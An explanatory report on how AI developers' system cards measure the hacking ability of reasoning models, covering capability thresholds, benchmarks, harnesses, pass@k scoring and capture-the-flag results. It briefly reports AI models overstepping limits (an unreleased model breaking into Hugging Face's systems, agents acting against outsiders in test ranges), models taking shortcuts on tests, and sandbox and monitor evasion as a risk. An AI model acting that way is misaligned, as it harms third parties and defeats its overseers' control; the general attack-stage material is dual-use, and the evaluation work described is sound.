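# Hacking and malware risk from reasoning models, as assessed in developers' system cards

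## System cards, reasoning models and the stages of a cyberattack

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model for safety and what safeguards it added. Hacking now takes up a large share of these documents, because many of the skills that make a language model useful to programmers, such as reading unfamiliar code and finding mistakes in it, are also useful to intruders. The cyber section gives the developer's estimate of how much of a cyberattack the model could carry out, either on its own or when used by an attacker.

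### What a system card contains

The company that trained the model writes the system card and usually releases the two together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, the day of the model's launch, and a change log at the top lists corrections and additions from the following weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, came out on 9 June and runs to more than 300 pages. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all its models together, while a system card covers one new model and how it changes that overall risk.

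*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, requires anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report before or at release. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information counts as the report, and the National Law Review lists the duty among those already in effect. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than what the cards cover. It includes a cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, if the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. It does not include help that a model gives to a human hacker, which OpenAI and Anthropic also assess.

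The Astra card covers cyber risk in its tenth part, "Preparedness", OpenAI's name for its work on severe risks. OpenAI first defines the capability threshold, the level of skill at which its own framework requires stronger safeguards. It then describes four public benchmarks, two internal ones, trials on real software supervised by its own security experts, and tests by an outside firm. Next it turns to safeguards, explaining which attackers it has in mind, how it trained the model to refuse them, how it monitors conversations, and how it vets people for trusted access, meaning a version with fewer cyber restrictions. Anthropic gives cyber its own chapter of about a dozen pages, in much the same order. It reports four capability tests (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, CyberGym and Firefox 147), adds findings from British government testers, and then describes attempts to break the safeguards. For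 its later card, on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept at least three of the four tests and added ExploitGym, which OpenAI also uses.

A system card still contains only some of the developer's information. OpenAI describes its safeguards section as a public summary of a longer internal report, and the company withholds details that could help attackers. California's law lets developers redact material for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, if they explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

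Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, and outside testers provide a partial check on such work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body. Its *Incident Report* describes its role as evaluating frontier models and uncovering risks before they reach the public. Irregular is a private security lab that tests models for offensive cyber ability and develops defences. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is AISI's American counterpart.

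### Why thinking time matters for hacking

Astra, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are reasoning models. Like other language models, they are first trained to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores each attempt (for example, by checking whether a program passes its tests or a final number is right), and the training procedure makes the kinds of reasoning that earned high scores more likely. Nobody has to write out the ideal reasoning. The trained model produces a long chain of thought before it answers. According to OpenAI, such models learn to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. A setting for reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons.

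Hacking plausibly rewards those habits, because much of it is trial and error with quick feedback. A model with a command line can read some code, guess where the flaw is, write an input to test the guess, run it, see whether the program crashes, and then guess again. The technology news site The Decoder, in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, reports that AISI found extra computation helps most where an agent can verify its own work, for example by testing an exploit, and barely helps where feedback is late or missing.

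An attacker also needs endurance, because a wrong turn early in an attack can waste everything after it. The attacker has to keep track of what has worked and back out of what has not. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that older models plateaued early because they lost track of their situation, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches, so extra steps mostly added cost. In tests that AISI ran with Irregular, models released in November 2025 made much better use of extra steps. AISI found that each doubling of the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) added about the same absolute amount to the success rate. AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the software around them, but comparing models that used the same type of software suggests that at least part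 of it came from the models.

Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, a taxonomy of the skills an attacker needs, leaves out planning and general reasoning because they are not specific to hacking. It notes, however, that weakness in these areas commonly holds AI systems back. Irregular also thinks that coding skill and cyber skill are probably correlated. A model can therefore score poorly on a hacking test because its general abilities are weak.

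### One attack from start to finish

Suppose an attacker wants to steal a company's customer records and then lock its files for ransom. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, learning who works there, which machines face the internet, and what security products the company uses. Then the attacker needs a vulnerability, a flaw in the company's software or its configuration. The flaw may be a zero-day, which the software's maintainers do not yet know about, or an N-day, which they have disclosed but the company has not patched.

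To use a software flaw, an attacker has to build an exploit, which is code or a sequence of actions that takes advantage of it. The goal is usually code execution, which means running the attacker's instructions on the target machine. An attacker can gain initial access by exploiting a server that faces the internet, or without an exploit, by using a stolen password or a convincing email. This is why Irregular puts phishing and software flaws under one heading, "infection vectors".

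An attacker's first access is often to a minor account on an unimportant machine. The attacker then raises their privileges, perhaps by exploiting a second flaw or using administrator credentials left on the system. With those privileges, they can move from machine to machine towards the customer database and the backups, which security specialists call lateral movement. This may require little special software, since attackers can do much of it with the operating system's own tools.

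Avoiding detection comes next in most lists, though the attacker has to do it at every step. Antivirus programs, traffic monitoring and logs can all end the operation early, and a careful attacker also tries to leave investigators little to find afterwards. The attacker does the damage last, copying out the records and running ransomware, a type of malware (software written to do harm). In a factory, the attacker might disrupt equipment instead.

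Different tests reach different parts of this sequence.

| Stage | Kind of test | Examples from the two cards |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Searches through the code of real software | OSS-Fuzz; OpenAI's expert-led trials |
| Building an exploit | Tasks that start from a known flaw | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Firefox 147 |
| First access | Exploits against a remote target; capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a secret string as the prize | ExploitGym |
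| Raising privileges | Exploits against an operating system's core; cyber ranges, which are simulated networks | OpenAI's operating-system trial; AISI's ranges |
| Moving through the network | Cyber ranges | AISI's ranges; Irregular's network attack simulations |
| Avoiding detection | Dedicated evasion challenges | Irregular's evasion challenges |
| Doing the damage | The final goal of a cyber range; requests for malware | AISI's ranges; Anthropic's ransomware tasks |

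The system cards cover the stages at the top of the table much more thoroughly than those at the bottom. There is no row for reconnaissance because AISI's ranges give the agent a starting point and an objective, and neither company lists a phishing test among its cyber capability tests. Unlike the other tasks, the ransomware tasks test whether Anthropic's safeguards hold, so Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete.

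### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The first two rows of the table need separate scores because a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Finding a flaw often ends with a crash, when an unusual input makes the program fail and reveals an error in how it handles memory. Using that error to take control of the machine is a separate task. Modern software places its data at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker cannot know in advance where to aim. It also often confines risky components in a sandbox, so taking over one of them gains the attacker little. An exploit developer usually works in steps, first turning the crash into the ability to read or alter memory at will, then using that ability to control what the program does next.

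The benchmarks test different stages of this process. In CyberGym, the model gets a general description of a known flaw in an open-source project and has to reproduce it, but doesn't have to write an exploit. Firefox 147 tests the next stage, where the model receives crashes that an earlier model found in the browser and must turn them into working exploits. In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets only an entry point into a fully patched program and has to find a flaw, then exploit it as fully as it can. Irregular also tests whether the model can recognise that a service runs a version with a known flaw and choose which of several such flaws to try, a skill that may spare an attacker from having to discover any flaws.

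The distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them also affects who benefits from a model's skill. Defenders have to find flaws before they can patch them, whereas a working exploit is one step closer to harm. But OpenAI points out that defenders also build exploits, to confirm that a flaw is real and decide what to fix first.

### How a test runs

Most of these tests have the same basic structure. The evaluator writes a prompt stating the goal and sets up a computer containing the target, often along with source code and ordinary tools such as a debugger. A program called a harness, or scaffold, connects the model to that computer. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to produce its next step. Each round is called a turn, and the model and harness together are called an agent.

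The computer is a container or a virtual machine, which should isolate the attack from other systems. Irregular told OpenAI that it tested Astra without public internet access. AISI used to allow internet access in its cyber ranges so that agents could download tools. It decided to tighten its internet controls after agents acted against outsiders in July 2026, as a later section describes.

Software must be able to verify that an attack succeeded, usually by checking for a flag, a secret string stored where only a successful attacker could read it. In Firefox 147, the agent must read a secret and copy it to another directory, which requires code execution beyond what JavaScript normally allows. Evaluators add further checks because models also find shortcuts. ExploitGym creates a new flag while the test runs, and a second AI agent then judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. ExploitBench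 replays an exploit under several random memory layouts, so an address copied from one run does not work in the next. ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, while ExploitBench awards up to 16 separate marks on the way to code execution.

Every run has a limit on tokens, turns, time or money. On ExploitBench, Anthropic allowed 300 turns, and in one variant the harness prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. In the work with Irregular, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, at an average cost of about $10, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI estimates, according to The Decoder, that an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. An agent may therefore fail at a long task because it reached its limit. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. OpenAI's ExploitBench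 score combines what the model achieved over five attempts at each flaw, which gives a higher figure than an average would.

The evaluator also has to choose which version of the model to test. A released model may refuse a hacking task, and a refusal is scored the same as an inability. One remedy is to test a helpful-only model, which is trained not to refuse. OpenAI reports scores from such a version in the biology part of the Astra card, and Anthropic used one for some of its biology tests. For cyber, Anthropic tested Mythos 5, which is available only to vetted partners, with its safeguards switched off. Fable 5, the public version, has the same underlying model, but separate classifiers detect cyber requests and on most interfaces route them to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a cyber test of Fable 5 would largely have measured Opus. AISI also switches off developers' cyber filters for its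 capability tests. Scores from these set-ups show what the model can do without its protections, and separate tests of the safeguards assess what a member of the public could get out of it.

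## The levels at which developers call hacking ability dangerous

A developer must decide how much hacking ability is too much before it can use a test score to judge whether to release a model. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and first placed a model at Critical on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's current policy has no level for hacking, and the other large developers define their levels so differently that their assessments are hard to compare.

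### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold is far higher than the one California's SB 53 sets for catastrophic risk.

OpenAI starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause such harm and how, then identifies the abilities that would make it more likely. The High level covers abilities that could make familiar kinds of attack so cheap and numerous that defenders fall behind. The Critical level covers a new kind of danger, in which someone acting alone could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

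A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. Hardened software has extra protections that make its flaws difficult to exploit.

Critical also has two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that the model, equipped with tools but working without human help, can find unknown flaws and build working exploits, at every level of severity, for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that the model, given only a broad goal, can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete attack on hardened targets.

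The levels differ most in when the safeguards have to be ready. A High model needs security controls while OpenAI is developing it and protections against misuse before outsiders get access to it. For hacking, but not for biology, a High model also needs protections against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) when OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

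Each of OpenAI's automated tests is supposed to have an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a level. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can find that the model has or has not reached the level, or it can ask for a deeper study by experts or outside testers. The group is not bound by the scores, because it also weighs other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

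The cyber tests for GPT-6 Astra fit this scheme loosely. For most of the biology tests in Astra's card, OpenAI gives a numerical threshold and reports whether the model scored above or below it, but the text of the cyber part gives no such thresholds. OpenAI combined the benchmarks and its expert-led trials to reach the Critical verdict for cyber, and readers cannot check that verdict against a threshold set beforehand.

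### From o3 to Astra

OpenAI first applied these rules to o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. According to their system card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found both models below High in every category. The evidence clearly supported the cybersecurity rating. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, tested o3 on offensive challenges, and the model solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It sometimes treated a small setback as a serious failure and abandoned a workable strategy. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

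By OpenAI's account, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity came ten months later, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) identifies GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as an earlier model treated this way. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed on 5 March as the first general-purpose model with the safeguards for High cyber ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, was also at High.

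OpenAI described itself as "treating" both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking as High, a word that describes a choice of safeguards. A company can make that choice because tests show the ability, or because it can no longer show that the ability is absent. The list of High models therefore partly reflects OpenAI's caution as well as measured skill.

With Astra, OpenAI took the two steps separately and in public. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after concluding from a few days of results that it could not rule out Critical ability. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test it. OpenAI's framework supports acting before Critical ability is confirmed,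 since it requires extra safeguards for models that the company only forecasts will reach Critical.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the finding itself on 1 September. By then the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which OpenAI partly distrusted because the model may have seen the tested flaws in training. OpenAI had also tested it on 20 newer flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and it had successfully attacked a hardened browser and operating system in trials. Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI's first warning.

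The threat model became more concrete over time. For Astra, OpenAI examined three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. It also considered harmful actions that Astra might take without a malicious user, both in internal work and in the released product.

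### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and stopped parts of it. How far this satisfied the rule about halting is less clear.

During a test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (a later section covers the incident). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Some Astra training and testing already met the new security requirements and went ahead, but a significant number of other Astra tasks stayed on hold. The largest planned training run restarted on 28 August, four days before the Critical designation.

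OpenAI also added internal controls that earlier models had not needed. It encrypted saved copies of Astra, required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and restricted access at first. Automated monitors check all work in which Astra uses tools. OpenAI estimates that this kind of monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. When a monitor detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff receive an urgent alert and should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

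On a strict reading of the framework, development of a Critical model should have stopped completely until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. On a looser reading, no halt was required, because Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September, and by then OpenAI had safeguards that it considered sufficient. But the looser reading would let a company that controls the date of its own finding always avoid the halt, by finishing the safeguards before announcing the level. The published dates are compatible with OpenAI having timed its finding this way, but they do not show that it did, since gathering the evidence may simply have taken three weeks.

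The promised update to the framework was also late, or at least slow. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was in progress, and OpenAI wrote the same day that a broader approach was still to come. The Astra card of 3 September still applies the April 2025 definition of Critical, essentially unchanged.

### Anthropic's missing threshold

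Anthropic used to describe a level for cyber capabilities. In January 2026 its policy still referred to "Cyber Operations", the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits or writing complex malware. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, has a table of abilities that call for stronger protections. Two rows cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems in sensitive positions, and one covers the automation of research. No row covers hacking. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish an extra risk analysis after a big jump in ability that bears on weapons, misalignment or automated research, but not after a jump in hacking skill alone.

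Anthropic gives a general reason for rewriting the policy, not one specific to hacking. It argues that the total risk depends on what all developers do, and that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development. The company therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It also says that the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritizes, and that its usage policy and other work address the rest.

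Yet Anthropic made one of its most restrictive decisions because of hacking ability. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. No threshold in Anthropic's policy required this, and the policy's changelog does not show Anthropic removing a cyber row since then. A revision of 2 April had clarified that Anthropic may consider pausing development or deployment even where its formal commitments do not apply.

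Anthropic held a model back without having a cyber level, so a company does not need one to act cautiously. But because no rule required that decision, Anthropic could decide differently next time, and outsiders would have no written rule to cite in objecting. The missing level also makes Anthropic's system cards harder to compare with OpenAI's, because Anthropic's contain scores and arguments about cyber risk but no rating that corresponds to High or Critical.

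### How the other developers draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. It has no entry for xAI or any Chinese developer. The table below shortens the definitions and updates Anthropic's entry.

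| Developer | Ability that counts as dangerous | Who carries out the attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | Zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets | The model alone |
| Google DeepMind (cyber uplift level 1) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not specified |
| Amazon | Discovery of valuable new vulnerabilities and automated exploitation of them | A moderately skilled person with the model's help |
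| Microsoft (High) | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | A person of low to medium skill with the model's help |
| Meta (Cyber 1 and 2) | Complete takeover of a well-protected corporate network; reliable exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | An automated system |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold since the policy of July 2026, at the latest | |

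Most of these definitions combine the fear that a model will let unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks with the fear that it will carry them out by itself. The Frontier Model Forum regards this as an emerging consensus, but the definitions still differ in ways that matter. A model that guides a beginner through an attack might cross Microsoft's line even if it couldn't break into anything on its own. One that finds excellent zero-days but needs expert direction could transform a professional attacker's work and still fall short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a model to work without human intervention.

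The Forum notes that its members' thresholds generally concern people with little skill and seldom address the best-resourced groups, such as those that work for states, although these groups could do the most damage. The Forum also leaves open how to count small amounts of help to a very large number of beginners.

Developers can also judge a model's risk by comparing it with models that are already available. Meta did this in its most detailed recent assessment, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a small coding model whose weights anyone can download. Meta rated the model's cyber risk "moderate" because it performed about as well as, or worse than, three other downloadable models. None of the four took over any of ten practice machines, even when given information about the flaws and the intermediate steps.

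The conclusion is believable for a model this weak, but the method would not work well for a strong one. Cyber 1 concerns the takeover of a corporate network, and Meta acknowledges that it did not test the model on a realistic one. Each attempt lasted at most 15 minutes. Public weights also allow others to retrain the model, but Meta did not test whether retraining could make it better at attacks or less likely to refuse.

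OpenAI's framework also takes rivals into account, but with more conditions. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is partly sound, since a safeguard achieves less when an attacker can use someone else's model. But each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no company had to justify.

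### Undefined words and expert judgement

OpenAI does not define "many" or "hardened", and the Astra verdict depends on both. OpenAI's own trials on hardened targets included a browser and an operating system. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, reported attacks with zero-days on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but no success against fully hardened targets. Security experts could reasonably disagree about whether these results amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

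When OpenAI announced the verdict, it said Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is close to the first condition for Critical but somewhat weaker, because it omits the requirement about all severity levels and doesn't call the systems critical. A strict reader could accept all the evidence and still put Astra just below the threshold.

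Here the vagueness led to more caution, as OpenAI declared a level that delayed its product and cost it money. But a company that wanted to stay below a threshold could just as easily use the same words to argue that three systems are not "many" or that a browser with one protection missing is not "hardened".

The required safeguards are no more precise. For High, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong, criticised this standard as uninformative about High in particular, because the same demand would be right at any level of danger.

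The Frontier Model Forum, presenting the developers' reply, concedes much of this. It accepts that words such as "significant" leave companies to use their own judgement, which may make safety standards difficult to compare. It also accepts that the industry has not agreed on what good security practice is, and it wants a common definition. But it argues that the alternatives are worse. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to measure, but more computing does not always mean more danger. A threshold based on the probability and size of the harm would measure the right thing, but nobody can estimate them reliably. Levels of ability are a compromise between the two. Because a single test is seldom conclusive, the Forum recommends that companies weigh several kinds of evidence together, though it admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

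The ExploitBench result is a good argument for the Forum's position. If OpenAI had set 90% on that benchmark as the threshold for Critical, Astra would have passed it, possibly in part because it remembered old vulnerabilities. OpenAI would then have rated the model Critical on the basis of a contaminated test. Because OpenAI used judgement instead, it was able to discount the score and build a fresher test.

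The Forum does not resolve who should exercise the judgement. At OpenAI, the people who interpret the evidence work for the company that wants to sell the model. Anthropic accepts a version of this criticism about the industry as a whole, writing in its policy that third parties would probably be the best judges of whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. Its own policy requires much less than that. An outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that can automate AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's own oversight bodies, requests a review, which may be private.

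### What the law adds

Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes them as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework and comply with it, as well as publish the transparency report described earlier. It does not set a level of hacking ability at which a company must stop. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. Developers who sign it agree to assess cyber offence as one of several "systemic risks", and they play a large part in deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

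Developers' legal documents do not always match their better-known safety policies. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in the Responsible Scaling Policy and deals with SB 53's statutory definition in separate compliance documents. Anthropic may therefore still have a legal duty to assess cyberattacks, even though the policy has no cyber row. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets out a process for assessing systemic risk, separate from the Preparedness Framework. This process draws on model evaluations, outside research, market analyses, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents, and it can continue for as long as the model is in use.

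In the cases that OpenAI describes, it has cooperated with governments on testing before release. It gave American and British government institutes early access to o3 and o4-mini to test the models' cyber abilities, and in August 2026 it promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on Astra.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, critics disputed whether the company had met SB 53, which gives legal force to a developer's own wording. The dispute is about the protections against misalignment that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework attaches to High cyber ability. In the column of required safeguards, OpenAI lists these protections for large-scale internal deployment and adds no condition. In the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, it describes a model that could get past its sandboxes and monitoring as a danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out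 a long series of actions without human direction.

If the condition in the second column also limits the first, a High model that lacks long-range autonomy does not need the extra protections. Otherwise, every High model needs them before large-scale internal use. Requiring them for every High model is the more natural reading, because a company that wanted an exception could have written it beside the requirement, but the text allows either. OpenAI's practice of "treating" models as High complicates matters further, since the framework's requirements apply to models that reach that level.

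## Hacking puzzles with planted flaws

OpenAI's January 2025 report on o3-mini listed only capture-the-flag challenges as cyber tests. These puzzles come from contests in which people hunt for flags in deliberately flawed systems. For more than a year, developers used puzzle scores as their main evidence that a model was still below a dangerous level. The best models now solve nearly all the puzzles, so the scores no longer distinguish leading models from each other, but older scores still show how quickly models gained these skills.

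### What the solver has to do

A simple puzzle might be a small website on a virtual machine, with the flag in a file that visitors should never see. The author has planted a bug in the site. The model gets the site's address and a command line with standard hacking tools, explores the site, finds the bug and uses it to read the file.

OpenAI uses five types of puzzle, one of which is web exploitation. In reverse engineering, the solver analyses a compiled program to find the weakness that reveals the flag, a hidden string. In binary exploitation, the solver looks for an input that makes a running program misbehave in a way that helps solve the puzzle. Cryptography puzzles protect the flag with faulty encryption, and the fifth type covers all other puzzles. OpenAI accepts a puzzle above high-school level only if solving it takes at least two linked steps and more than copying a textbook example.

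Harder puzzles can involve several machines. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes one in which the model was given only the information that the flag was on one of four computers in a small network. The model first attacked that computer directly and failed. It then scanned the network, found a shared drive that anyone could open, and found in the log files how the machines identified themselves to each other. It used this information to impersonate a server that the target trusted, and the target sent it the flag. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not solved this puzzle.

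### The main collections

OpenAI's internal set contained more than 100 publicly available puzzles, which an in-house security expert sorted into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. Public puzzles are varied and easy to obtain, but people often post solutions to them, so OpenAI reported only the scores o3 achieved without web browsing. This precaution does not help if the solutions were in the training data.

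Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 challenges from past contests, so different developers can report scores on the same tasks. Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models on its own "key skills" challenges.

The UK's AISI has a suite of about 95 "narrow" cyber tasks, each of which tests a particular skill in a self-contained setting. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts them by the experience a person would need. The lowest tier suits someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. At least part of the suite is private. When AISI tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it had developed 32 of its 47 challenges itself and had not published them.

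Irregular (called Pattern Labs until 2025) wrote the Atomic Challenges, which cover three domains. Network attack simulation tests whether a model understands common attack sequences, network protocols and equipment such as firewalls. Vulnerability research and exploitation tests reverse engineering, code analysis and similar skills. The third domain is evasion, which a later section discusses alongside malware.

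### One success in twelve attempts

OpenAI's usual figure for its puzzles is pass@12, the share that a model solves at least once in 12 attempts. If the model has a chance *p* of solving a puzzle each time, and the attempts are independent, then its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves the puzzle in 10% of attempts therefore has a pass@12 of about 72%, since the probability of at least one success in 12 attempts is 1 − 0.9^12. At a 1% success rate, pass@12 is about 11%. At 30%, it is nearly 99%, even though the model fails most of its attempts.

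OpenAI runs each puzzle 16 times and calculates pass@12 from those runs. It writes that it records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which may mean that it scores the best 12 runs rather than 12 picked at random. If only one of the 16 runs succeeds, a random 12 would include it three times out of four, so the puzzle would count as 75% solved. Scoring the best 12 would give full credit, because they always include the successful run.

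Other testers use different measures. AISI mostly reports the average success rate over five attempts, which estimates the chance of success on a single try (pass@1), and sometimes adds pass@5. A 70% average from AISI therefore indicates a much more reliable model than a 70% pass@12 from OpenAI would on the same tasks. Irregular reports the average success rate for each domain and the number of challenges the model solved at least once.

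The formula also assumes that every puzzle is equally difficult for the model, which real results contradict. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 had a pass@1 of 66.7% and a pass@5 of 90.5% on AISI's expert tasks. With the same two-in-three chance on every task, it would have reached 99.6% in five attempts. GPT-5.4 went from 52.4% to 71.4%, where equal difficulty would have given about 98%. Both models must have been solving some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. More attempts at the tasks they hardly ever solve add little, so extra attempts help less than the formula suggests.

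The more relevant figure depends on the attack. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program at home can try 12 or 1,200 times, limited only by computing time, while someone inside a company's network may get caught after the first mistake. OpenAI used pass@1 for CVE-Bench, a test on flawed web applications, partly because some detection systems flag repeated failed attempts.

### From o1 to a saturated test

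o1, one of the first reasoning models, showed no clear overall lead at hacking puzzles when the American and British institutes tested it together before its release in December 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, it solved 45% of 40 public challenges, including three cryptography puzzles that no comparison model solved, while the best comparison model solved 35%. (NIST's summary does not name the set, but its size matches Cybench's.) On the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, o1 scored 36% and the best comparison model scored 46%. The tested version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which the institutes only partly worked around, so these scores may understate o1's ability.

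OpenAI's internal scores then rose fast, with one apparent collapse in the middle.

| Model | Date | Version of OpenAI's set | Professional-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Original | 21% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Original | 41% |
| o3 | April 2025 | Original | 59% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Rebuilt | 27% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Rebuilt | 76% |

The last two scores come from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI does not give a difficulty level for GPT-5's 27%, but compares it directly with the 76%, which is for professional puzzles. These two scores are not comparable with the first three, because OpenAI removed trivial puzzles and added recent ones in July 2025. On the new set, OpenAI found GPT-5 and o3 about equal, so GPT-5's lower score in the table does not mean it was worse at hacking.

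The jump from 27% to 76% in three months is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) attributes much of it to compaction, which lets a model continue past the limit of its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). Hacking tools produce long logs that fill this window quickly. OpenAI let the new model use up to ten windows in its cyber tests, whereas it had limited o3-mini to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt.

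Irregular tested the same model without making full use of compaction and found no improvement over GPT-5. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 and 1. The puzzles differed from those in the other test, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But they suggest that much of the gain came from the model's ability to keep working for longer, and that a tester who did not allow for this could have missed the gain. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evidently shared this concern, since it recommended continued efforts to ensure that outside testers draw out a model's full ability.

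OpenAI still rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High. But in December 2025 it announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High, and two months later it treated a model as High for the first time.

In 2026, models reached or neared the maximum scores on these puzzles. Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench in April. MindFort, a security company, quotes OpenAI's preview card for GPT-5.6 as reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's internal set. In September, OpenAI retired that set, which it had used to assess High ability, as saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show much further improvement.

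Irregular's Atomic Challenges followed the same course. The table gives average success rates in the two domains other than evasion.

| Model | Network attack simulation | Vulnerability research and exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 37% | 41% |
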